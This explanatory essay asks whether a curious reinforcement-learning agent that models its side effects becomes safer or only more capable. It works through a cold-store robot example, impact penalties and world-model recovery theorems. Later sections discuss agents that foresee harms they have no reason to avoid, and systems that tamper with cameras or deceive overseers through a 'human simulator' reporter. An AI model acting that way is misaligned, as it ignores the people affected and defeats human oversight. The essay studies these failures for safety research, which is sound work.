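# Whether modeling a side effect makes an agent's harms foreseeable or merely reachable

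## What a curious agent models, and the two readings

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent learns by trial and error to increase its total reward, a numerical score for the results of its actions. Some agents also learn to predict what their actions will lead to. To speed up that learning, researchers often add a second reward for encountering things the agent predicts badly, which is why such agents are called curious. A curious agent learns about parts of its surroundings that have nothing to do with its job, and whether this makes it safer is debatable. Nobody can prevent a harm unless something predicts it, but predicting a harm doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to avoid it, and the added knowledge can also enable the agent to do more, including more harm.

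### States, rewards and world models

At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. It then gets a *reward*, a single number, and the world moves to a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its *policy*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this standard set-up, known as a Markov decision process. The agent is trained to find a policy with high *value*, which is the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. What the designers want affects training only through the reward, so if the reward does not depend on whether a vase is intact, the agent loses no reward by breaking it.

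A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as a model of how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on what the agent does. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a model that only watches can learn which events go together without learning what would happen if the agent did something else.

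Camera images are too large to predict pixel by pixel, so most learned world models use a *latent*, a compressed internal description of the current situation. An encoder computes the latent from past observations and actions. A dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current one and a candidate action. Feeding each prediction back into the dynamics model produces an imagined future (a rollout) before the agent has moved.

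Compression means leaving things out, and designers choose what to leave out. Kim arranges existing designs along a spectrum. At one end, the latent must hold enough to reconstruct the whole image. Towards the other end, it holds only what the agent needs to work out values, as in the game-playing system MuZero. A *task-minimal model*, which keeps only what is needed to predict or earn the task's reward, belongs near this end.

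*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea exact. Given a policy and a function v that assigns each state a number, a model's Bellman update for a state is the expected value of r + γ·v(s′), where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in other ways. A model therefore need not distinguish between outcomes that differ only in details that don't affect r or v.

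Value equivalence allows this ignorance but doesn't require it, since a perfect model of the world also qualifies. Limited capacity makes the ignorance more likely. In Kim's view, reconstructing the image becomes a liability once it uses up capacity on details irrelevant to action, so optimizing for performance pushes the model towards forgetting them. This pressure weakens as the agent has more to do. Grimm and colleagues show that with S states, A actions and known rewards, the model's predictions can vary in at most S·(S·A − m·k) dimensions, where m and k count the linearly independent policies and functions that the model has to support. Only the true model is left when m equals A and k equals S, and an agent with a single task is far from that point.

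Curiosity is another way for an agent to build up its model. A *curiosity objective* is a training reward for encountering what the agent predicts badly, is uncertain about or has rarely seen, whatever the task. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) helped to popularize the simplest version, in which the agent predicts the result of its action and receives a reward that grows with the prediction error. This draws the agent to the places where its model is worst. The model improves as it trains on data from those visits, so the reward shrinks and the agent moves on to something else it can't yet predict. Because the reward doesn't depend on the task, a mechanism irrelevant to the agent's job can be just as good a source of surprise as a relevant one, and the agent learns how both work. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*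 (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which the curiosity reward never enters the model's own training loss and changes the model only through the experience the agent collects.

### Which parts of the world are side effects

Everything in the agent's surroundings can be sorted by whether the agent can affect it and whether the reward depends on it. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a person who opens a curtain to let in the sun and startles a bird outside, while a plane crosses the sky. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same sorting with driving a car.

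| | The reward depends on it | The reward ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can affect it** | The curtain; the car's speed and position | The bird; the music in the car |
| **The agent cannot affect it** | The weather; the surrounding vehicles | The plane; the remote scenery |

*Side effects*, in the top right cell, are changes that the agent's actions cause but that the task's reward does not depend on. "Depends" includes indirect dependence. Liu and colleagues count anything with a causal path to a present or future reward, so a change that later slows the agent down belongs in the left column, even if nobody intended it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly count breaking a vase while crossing a room as a side effect, but not breaking eggs for an omelette, because the omelette can't be made without breaking them.

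Wang and colleagues built their method to remove everything outside the top left cell. Liu and colleagues object that this removes too much, since a driver who ignores other cars will drive badly. But both groups would leave out the bird. Wang and colleagues write that such information can be "safely discarded", meaning without losing reward. Pathak and colleagues instead want the features used for curiosity to cover whatever the agent can control and whatever can affect the agent, and to drop only what fits neither description, like leaves moving in a breeze. Their rule keeps the bird, and this difference is why curiosity bears on side effects.

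Neither question is about whether a change is bad. The bird will come back, and the music harms nobody. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to expect side effects to be negative on average, since they disturb a state of affairs that people may have arranged to suit themselves, but this doesn't identify which side effects are harmful. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) notes that a latent trained only to reconstruct images has no explicit mechanism for separating the four cells, so it adds one.

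### The cold-store door

Suppose a robot carries crates of food from a cold store to a loading bay, and its reward counts the crates that arrive. The robot has to open a heavy door to reach the bay, so even a task-minimal model includes the door as an obstacle. But such a model can leave out that if the door stays open, the store warms up and the food on the shelves eventually spoils. The reward counts crates of spoiled food the same as any others. The robot can therefore affect the store's temperature, but the reward ignores it, so letting the temperature rise is a side effect, in this case a harmful one.

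Before it started work, this robot trained under a curiosity objective. It opened the door, left it open, and came back to temperature readings and softened cartons that its model had failed to predict. By the end of training, the model predicted them well. Now the robot is on shift, holding a crate, and going back to shut the door would take a little time.

### Two readings of the same knowledge

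On the first reading, the curious robot is safer because its knowledge makes the harm *foreseeable*, meaning that someone or something can predict it from the robot's model before the robot acts. Three kinds of safeguard could use that prediction. An *overseer* is a person or program that inspects the agent's predictions or actions and can intervene. An *impact penalty* reduces the reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own future options. A *safety filter* is a separate check that replaces a proposed action when it predicts that the action leads to a labelled failure. With any of these safeguards, a robot with a task-minimal model still makes the same forecast whether the door is open or shut, apart from the delay, so even a severe penalty computed from that forecast can't separate the two plans. In its strongest form, this reading is that every safeguard that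 works through the agent's model needs the model to represent the harm, and that curiosity is what leads the model to represent harms outside the task. An overseer with an independent model of the cold store wouldn't need the robot's, but somebody would have to build a new model for each building.

Work on impact penalties gives this reading some support. Amodei and colleagues warn that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the agent represents the state. A spinning fan, for example, can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact when the penalty is calculated, so the penalty misses the damage unless it also compares what will happen later with and without the action. In the cold store, too, the harm occurs well after the robot has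 left.

The second reading accepts all of this but denies that it makes the robot safer. On this view, safety depends on a predicted outcome's *weight*, meaning how much it counts in the agent's choice. If a predicted harm has zero weight, the agent chooses as it would if there were no harm. A robot that foresees the spoiled food and one that does not both leave the door open, because shutting it would take time away from the crates. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others, and that the agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task.

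A state is *reachable* here if the agent can find a plan for it with the model it has, which is narrower than what is physically possible. The robot could always physically warm the cold store. Since its curious phase, it can also plan to do so if a later goal makes that useful. Researchers want curiosity because it allows this kind of reuse. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) presents an agent that explores without any rewards and then uses its model for tasks it is given only afterwards. The strongest form of the second claim is therefore that curiosity increases what the agent can bring about, good or bad, without adding anything that counts against the bad outcomes.

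In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on video games with curiosity as the only reward. They removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death became "just another transition", to be avoided only if it was boring. The agents did avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The same objective would have favored death if it had led somewhere new, so the agents' behavior only looked like caution.

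Kenneth Craik gave an early version of the first reading in a 1943 passage that Keller and colleagues open with. He argued that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives and react to emergencies in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". Unlike the robot, which has only a crate count, the organisms Craik was writing about already have something to lose.

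### Four conditions

Both readings can be true of the same robot. They part over what it takes to get from a modeled harm to an avoided one, and that takes four things:

1. The latent encodes the harm, or at least the facts from which it follows. For the robot, these include the temperature of the store as well as the position of the door.
2. The model predicts the harm before the act. Someone or something has to run the forecast for the action under consideration, far enough ahead, and the forecast has to be right.
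3. Something marks the predicted outcome as a harm. A label from a person can do this, and so can a penalty that treats every large change as suspect.
4. That mark has weight in the choice, enough to outweigh whatever the agent gains by going ahead.

An agent can also avoid a harm by luck, as happened with death in the video games. The conditions apply to harms that an agent avoids because it or a safeguard predicted them.

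*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows that a world model can encode the current state well and still predict future states badly. The paper tests three current kinds of world model on deliberately simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers could read positions from the latents with little error in most conditions, and velocities less accurately, but the rollouts were much worse. On the cart problem, forecasts from camera images diverged from the true path within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Two of the three models came with controllers trained on task reward, and these could still score highly. In a further test, the researchers kept the encoding perfect and added noise only to the dynamics. The state remained fully readable while the forecasts got worse. Results on problems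 with so few variables don't settle how larger models behave. Still, if an overseer finds the store's temperature in the robot's latent, that alone doesn't show that the robot's model can forecast spoiled food some hours from now.

Curiosity affects encoding and prediction through the experience it supplies. It doesn't affect whether anything marks the outcome as a harm, or how much weight that mark carries. Those have to come from the reward, a safeguard or a person. Each proof, experiment and incident in the evidence should therefore be judged by which of the four conditions it examined and which its designers supplied by hand.

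## The argument about knowledge that has no weight in a choice

A simple calculation shows how much a robot's choice depends on the weight it gives to a side effect. Suppose the crate-carrying robot can choose between routes to the loading bay. It earns a reward of 10 for each delivery, minus 1 for each minute on the way. If stock spoils, the owner loses 20, but the reward doesn't include this loss. The owner's expected value for a route is therefore the robot's reward minus 20 times the chance of spoilage.

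The designer can also add an impact penalty. This one subtracts β·p, where p is the chance of spoilage that the robot's own world model predicts and β is a number that the designer sets. The robot takes the route with the highest score:

score = 10 − minutes − β·p

Most penalties have a harder job than this one, because here somebody has already picked out spoilage as the thing to penalize.

### Case A: the robot already knows the harmful route

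In case A, the robot knows two routes, regardless of how it was trained. One takes 4 minutes and has a 0.5 chance of spoiling stock, and the other takes 6 minutes and spoils nothing. The robot's reward is 6 for the short route and 4 for the long one. For the owner, the short route is worth 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −4 and the long one is worth 4.

A robot with a task-minimal model compares 6 with 4 and takes the short route. A curious robot may predict the spoilage perfectly, but without a penalty the prediction doesn't enter the score, so it makes the same comparison and takes the same route, and the owner gets −4 in both cases.

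If β is 5, the curious robot's score for the short route falls to 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so it takes the long route and the owner is better off by 8. The penalty works whenever β is above 4, because 6 − 0.5β is then less than 4.

The same penalty has no effect on the task-minimal robot, because p is 0 for both routes in its model. The scores stay at 6 and 4 however large β is.

### Case B: curiosity reveals the harmful route

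In case B, both robots know the safe 6-minute route, but only the curious one has discovered a 3-minute route through the cold store. This route has a 0.9 chance of spoiling stock. The task-minimal robot takes the safe route because it knows no other, and the owner gets 4. Without a penalty, the curious robot takes the new route for a reward of 7, and the owner gets 7 − 18 = −11.

With β at 5, the new route scores 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so the curious robot goes back to the safe one. It does so whenever 7 − 0.9β is less than 4, which happens when β is above 3.33. In general, the threshold is the extra reward from the harmful route divided by the extra chance of harm that the model predicts. The robot is slightly easier to deter from the more destructive route here because that route adds proportionately more risk than reward.

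The table gives the owner's expected value in each situation, including the one where a robot has discovered the new route but hasn't learned that using it spoils stock.

| Routes in the model | Spoilage in the model | No penalty | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: 4 and 6 minutes | No | −4 | −4 |
| Case A: 4 and 6 minutes | Yes | −4 | 4 |
| Case B: 6 minutes only | No | 4 | 4 |
| Case B: 3 and 6 minutes | No | −11 | −11 |
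| Case B: 3 and 6 minutes | Yes | −11 | 4 |

Modeling spoilage helps when a penalty exists and the robot would otherwise have done the harm. Curiosity harms the owner when it makes a harmful route available and no penalty exists. In case B, even a working penalty only makes the curious robot do as well as the ignorant one. The robot that knows the route but not the harm does worst, because no value of β can improve its choice.

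Whether curiosity is worth having therefore depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose that half of shifts look like case A and half like case B, and that the penalty works in a fraction s of them. Curiosity gains the owner 8 in case A when the penalty works and loses 15 in case B when it doesn't, so it benefits the owner on average only if 8s is greater than 15(1 − s), which means s must be above about 0.65. That threshold is specific to this example, but any real version of the question has the same unknowns.

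### How heavy the penalty has to be

A β of 5 is enough in both cases, but this is partly luck, because it gives spoilage only a quarter of the weight the owner does. A 3-minute route with a 0.5 chance of spoilage is worth 7 − 10 = −3 to the owner, but with β = 5 it scores 4.5 and beats the safe route. A very large β causes the opposite mistake. The owner would want the robot to take a 4-minute route with a 0.05 chance of spoilage, since it is worth 5 and the safe route is worth 4, but with β = 100 its score drops to 1. Only β = 20 ranks every possible pair of routes as the owner would.

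The robot's choice also depends on its forecast. With β at 5, the curious robot avoids the harmful route in case A only if it predicts a chance of spoilage above 0.4, and in case B only above 0.6. Raising β to 20 lowers these thresholds to 0.1 and 0.15. A heavier penalty can make up for a forecast that underestimates the chance of spoilage, as long as the forecast still rates spoilage as more likely on the harmful route.

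### Bensinger's genie

Rob Bensinger made the general argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine could not be both dangerous and badly confused about what people want. Loosemore's reasoning was that a machine that took "maximize human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would get so much else wrong that it could never become powerful.

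Bensinger accepts that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant. He imagines someone who asks such a machine to fulfill their values and ends up standing in a heap of ashes. This person wonders whether the machine was too stupid, too weak or full of hatred, and finds a reason to reject each. They overlook the possibility that the machine understood the wish but had no goal of carrying it out as they meant it.

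He explains this by the order of events. Programmers write a first version, the seed, which then rewrites itself into something much more capable. The final machine's goals come from what the programmers put into the seed, when they understood human values imperfectly and the seed perhaps didn't understand them at all. The final machine may understand those values better than the programmers do. It may even predict that they would regret what they wrote, but their regret won't affect its choices unless its goals already give weight to it. Telling the seed to adopt better values once it understands them doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers would have to specify in code what "better values" are, and any error in that would carry over too.

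The robot is in the same position on a smaller scale. Even if its model included the spoilage, the owner's loss of 20 and the fact that the owner forgot to put this loss in the reward, its reward would still be 10 minus the minutes. Bensinger also observes that intelligence is useful for nearly any goal, while friendliness towards people is useful for very few. Someone who cares only about the crate count has good reason to give the robot a better model of the building, but not to penalize spoiled food in its reward.

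People disagree about what Bensinger's essay claims. Its title has become shorthand for an AI that understands an instruction and disregards it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this misreads Bensinger. On his reading, the danger is that the machine cares too much about the function its programmers gave it and maximizes it exactly, without caring about the intention behind it.

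The passages about the seed support Barnett. But Bensinger also writes that a real wish-granting machine would follow spoken commands, if at all, in whatever way suited its own values, which is closer to the popular reading. The two readings call for different repairs. If the reward omits spoilage, the owner should add it. If the reward already includes spoilage but the trained robot ignores it, the owner should fix the training instead. In both cases, spoilage has zero weight until someone makes the right repair.

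### Barnett's reply from language models

Barnett's larger point is that events have weakened part of the old argument. He claimed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, both understands instructions and carries them out as the user intended. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger also worked. Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and gets a flooded room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

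Barnett separates understanding human values from being able to state them in a form that others can use. A machine that only understands them might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when someone asks whether an outcome is good or bad, and Barnett judges its answers to be nearly as good as an average person's. He thinks this goes a long way towards solving a problem that MIRI's researchers used to describe as hard, which is to write down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximizing that function, and he accepts that getting an AI to care is a separate problem.

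For the robot, this is progress on the third of the four conditions, that something marks the predicted outcome as a harm. A language model could read the forecast and flag the spoiled food, so nobody would have to list it in advance. If Barnett is right about behavior, training has also given some unstated harms weight in language models' own choices. But his evidence doesn't extend to a robot rewarded only for its crate count. Somebody would still have to make the robot's score depend on what the language model flags.

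In the comments under Barnett's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was always shaping what it prefers. Another comment supporting this view compares progress on prediction to finding smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which helps but doesn't address the main obstacle. Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of saying that AI would fail to understand people.

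A defender of MIRI's position argued in the thread that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. Someone who reasons badly about biochemistry will probably make noticeable mistakes elsewhere too, but caring less about human welfare doesn't make anyone worse at predicting the stars. The argument also applies to curiosity, because a curiosity objective works by correcting false beliefs in this way. It improves the robot's forecasts but doesn't change its preferences.

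Another commenter objected that training corrects a system on whatever its trainers choose to measure. If half of the training examples punish wrong preferences, the system is penalized for them as much as for wrong beliefs. This is a fair answer about language models, whose developers train them on examples of good conduct. In the robot's case, accepting it means accepting the second reading, because the correction comes from the extra training and not from the curiosity.

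Knowledge might also affect goals more directly. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that an AI can know a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that understanding a concept early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motivation. Natural selection could not point human desires directly at genetic fitness, because for most of history people had no such concept. An AI system may have concepts like honesty and harmlessness while developers are still training its motives. This differs from Bensinger's story, where the understanding comes too late to be of use. But on this argument knowledge helps later training, so it makes no difference to a robot that won't be trained further.

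It is also hard to establish how reliably current systems do what people mean. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* that the major benchmarks measure what AI can do, but none measures whether it does what the user means. A friend fetching you coffee, for example, won't snatch a cup from a stranger, even though you never mentioned strangers. Schneier and Raghavan propose a metric for this gap. Barnett's claim rested mostly on ordinary chatbot use, but agents that act over many steps have more chances to cause side effects, and some have since named a harm and gone ahead anyway.

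### Intended and merely foreseen outcomes

Another commenter in the thread asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, and what that would mean. Work on intention partly answers this by turning the question into one about what an agent would do in different circumstances.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. The person at the lever foresees his death but doesn't intend it, because they would pull the lever even if he were going to survive.

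Their definition makes this into a calculation. The agent has probabilities over causal models of the world and a utility for each way things could turn out. Take the action a that it chose, some alternatives to a, and a set O of outcome variables. Now suppose that the variables in O would take the values that a gives them even if the agent did something else. The agent intends to affect O if this makes some alternative a′ at least as good as a:

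E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ of E[u(a′, with O held at its value under a)]

O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set passes the test. Otherwise, it could include irrelevant outcomes. (The full definition counts any part of such a set, to handle agents with several reasons for acting.) To intend a particular value of O, the agent must also consider that value possible and not prefer any other value it considers possible. A surgeon who operates on a dangerous tumor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the death that may follow.

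In case A without a penalty, the robot takes the short route, which scores 6, over the long route, which scores 4. If the long route caused the same spoilage as the short one, it would still score 4, and the robot would still take the short route. If the long route instead took the same 4 minutes as the short one, it would also score 6, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the short route. The robot therefore intends to save time and merely foresees the spoilage. With β at 5, the robot takes the long route, which scores 4. If the stock were certain to stay fresh either way, the short route would score 6 and the robot would take it, so the robot takes the long route in order to keep the stock fresh.

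This suggests testing for weight by removing the harm from the model, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the choice changes. Without a penalty, the scores are 6 and 4 both before and after, so the knowledge had no weight. With β at 5, removing the harm changes the scores from 3.5 and 4 to 6 and 4, and the choice flips. The test misses weights that are too small to change the choice. With β at 3, the short route scores 4.5 and wins with or without spoilage in the model. The test detects this weight only if the alternatives change too, for instance if someone offers the robot a safe 5-minute route, which scores 5. The robot takes that route only if spoilage is in the model.

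Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the earlier definition can count an agent as intending an outcome it cannot influence. A recommender system could count as intending the viewer to fall asleep with the app running, because that happens to give the system its best result. Their version avoids this flaw and still separates side effects from intentions. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. The car's destruction is a side effect because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurance money were coming anyway.

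Two theorems by Ward and colleagues closely match the two readings. The first says that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. A robot without spoilage in its model therefore can't choose a route in order to keep the stock fresh. The second says that intention also requires a causal path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. Without a penalty, no path runs from spoilage to the reward, so spoilage can't be a reason for or against anything, however detailed the model becomes. A penalty adds the missing path. Ward and colleagues also prove that such a path makes intention possible for some choice of numbers, but this doesn't guarantee it. In the warehouse, the right numbers are the values of β above the threshold.

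They also give a version of the test that doesn't require access to the agent's model. An observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its behavior. In the video game CoinRun, researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent that had always found it at the end of the level. The agent kept running to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course. In the warehouse, a penalized curious robot and a task-minimal robot in case B look equally careful while goods on the shelves can spoil. If the owner sealed the shelves so that nothing could spoil, the curious robot would switch to the short route, while the task-minimal robot would keep taking the only route it knows.

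The test is less reliable with language models, because adding a sentence to the prompt changes more than the one outcome the test is supposed to hold fixed. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that an ambulance was already on its way to a user with a suspected heart attack, it stopped urging the user to call for help and advised aspirin. That fits an intention to get help to the user. But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

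The verdict also depends on how the model divides up the world. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a trolley that stops only because it hits the man on the side track. The person at the lever intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Nobody chooses these divisions by hand in a learned latent, so an overseer has to find them before running the test.

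Responsibility depends on more than intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much an action raised the chance of a bad outcome, and reduce it if the alternative was costly. With a cost scale of 10, the degree of blame is 0.5 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.4 for the short route in case A and 0.9 × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.63 for the new route in case B. The figure for case A would be zero if it were calculated with the task-minimal robot's beliefs. But they allow beliefs other than the agent's own to be used, and give the example of a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. An owner who could have known about the spoilage is therefore still to blame after buying a robot that can't predict it.

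### Why both readings can be true of one robot

A task-minimal robot models the 4-minute and 6-minute routes but not spoilage. A curious robot also models the 3-minute route through the cold store and the chance of spoilage on all three routes. Without a penalty, the task-minimal robot gives the owner −4 and the curious one gives −11. With the penalty at β = 5, the task-minimal robot still gives −4 and the curious one gives 4.

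The second reading is right that curiosity made things worse by 7 when spoilage had no weight. The first is right that curiosity made things better by 8 when spoilage had weight, and that no penalty on spoilage could have achieved this with the task-minimal model. These results are compatible because they describe the same robot under different scoring rules. The readings conflict only if someone takes the first to mean that knowledge is enough, or the second to mean that knowledge is useless for safety.

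Small penalties give results in between. When β is below 2.5, the curious robot takes the 3-minute route. Between 2.5 and 4, it takes the 4-minute route, which leaves the owner with −4, no better than with the task-minimal robot. It takes the safe route only when β is above 4. If somebody then switches off the penalty, or it stops working, the owner loses 15 with the curious robot and nothing with the task-minimal one.

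## Formal results on what an overseer can recover from an agent

The penalty on spoilage used the robot's own forecast as if the designer could look it up. In a trained network, that forecast is spread over many unlabeled numbers. Some agents have no separate world model to search, because their training adjusts only the policy. The penalty therefore depends on whether anyone else can extract what the agent has learned.

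### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's choices reveal how its environment works, provided the agent is good enough at enough goals. An overseer may therefore not have to look inside the agent to learn this.

The formal setup is an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other. Instead of a reward, it gets a goal, such as reaching a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its *depth*.

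The proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and that, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

Suppose an overseer wants to know P, the chance that stock spoils when the robot leaves through the open door. Fresh stock arrives after each trial, so the trial can be repeated. The overseer gives the robot an either-or goal covering ten departures: turn left and then have the stock spoil at most k times, or turn right and then have it spoil more than k times. A capable robot turns towards the likelier outcome. It will usually turn right when k is 0, but it will turn left when k is 10, because the stock can't spoil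 more than ten times. The overseer raises k one step at a time and notes the value at which the robot switches from right to left.

If P is 0.5, the chance of at most four spoilages is 0.38 and the chance of at most five is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore switches at k = 5, and the overseer estimates P as 5/10. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch at any k from 4 to 6. The overseer needs only the first turn, so they can stop the robot before it spoils anything.

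Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, a goal depth of n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. With δ = 0.9, the agent might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if n = 1,001, the error is still at most 0.071. Even an agent that mostly fails at very long tasks must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment to do as well as it does.

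The bound is much less useful for rare events, which include many of the harms overseers worry about. If P is 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred harm as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited skill or short horizons don't need to learn low-probability transitions.

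The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal that its next action must achieve, but has no guaranteed skill at longer ones, its choices put no useful limit on any transition probability. It only has to know which action is best. It can shut the door to keep the store cold at the next step without knowing whether leaving it open carries a 10% or a 90% risk.

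Richens and colleagues tested the method on simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. Even an environment this small has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to estimate, and each requires its own series of questions. The researchers leave methods for larger environments to future work.

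### Narrow agents and curious agents

The proof needs the agent to be good at only about n goals for each transition, but those goals must be about that transition. In the cold store, they are goals about how often the stock spoils. A robot that has only delivered crates has shown no skill at them, so the theorem gives no reason to believe its policy contains the chance of spoilage. This agrees with the earlier result on value equivalence.

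Curiosity alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise either. The premise requires skill at achieving goals, and a robot might explore the cold store thoroughly but still plan badly. It would then know more than an overseer could recover from its choices. But if exploring makes the robot good at goals involving temperature, the overseer can use the robot's choices to recover what it has learned about temperature.

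A robot that is good at the goal "spoil the stock more than k times" can spoil the stock on request, so the skill that makes the harm foreseeable to an overseer also makes it reachable for the robot. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can produce good policies for any well-defined objective. Their theorem therefore supports both readings of curiosity.

Two extensions from 2026 clarify how far the guarantee goes. In one of them, *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent of the kind they study can't keep to any fixed failure rate across all goals once goals can be arbitrarily deep. They therefore test an agent one transition at a time and certify the transitions on which it performs well. On certified transitions, their error bound is tighter than the original. In one comparison at a depth of 100, it was 0.67%, against 5.31%.

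Lu and colleagues show that, outside the certified transitions, a false world model can explain the agent's behavior as well as the true one. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. When the researchers put a pen and paper on uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. An agent can succeed at its task with a completely wrong model of everything irrelevant to that task, including the agent's own side effects.

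Their certificate also requires the overseer to already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. An owner who has measured how often an open door spoils stock can check whether the robot's model reflects that frequency. The procedure can't alert an owner to a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The theorem still holds, with a somewhat larger error, if the agent chooses partly at random and δ is below 0.5. It also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, as long as the goals refer to the actual state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot must know about spoilage if it is asked to keep the stock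 fresh, but may not need to if it is asked only to keep the camera image looking normal.

### The guarded vault

An owner who relies on cameras to check a building is in practice asking for good camera images. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the resulting problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

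A thief could take the diamond and put something in front of the lens that makes it look as if the diamond were still there. The predictor may well represent the theft, because that helps it predict later footage, but people see only the footage. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that some of the system's own action sequences could also tamper with the cameras, and a search for actions that produce good-looking footage may select them.

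An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer and hope that it will also be right in the others. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two very different reporters: a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both answer correctly when people can see what is happening, but when the footage is misleading, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

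The cold store shows how training can favor the simulator. Suppose the stock spoils on 20 of 100 shifts, and the owner judges each shift by looking at the cartons. The owner notices 15 of the 20 and labels the other 85 shifts "fine". If the robot's forecasts are perfect, a direct translator matches 95 of the owner's labels, and training penalizes it for correctly reporting the five spoiled shifts the owner missed. The simulator, which predicts the owner's judgment, matches all 100. If the owner then buys a thermometer and corrects the five labels, both reporters match all 100, so the labels no longer favor the simulator.

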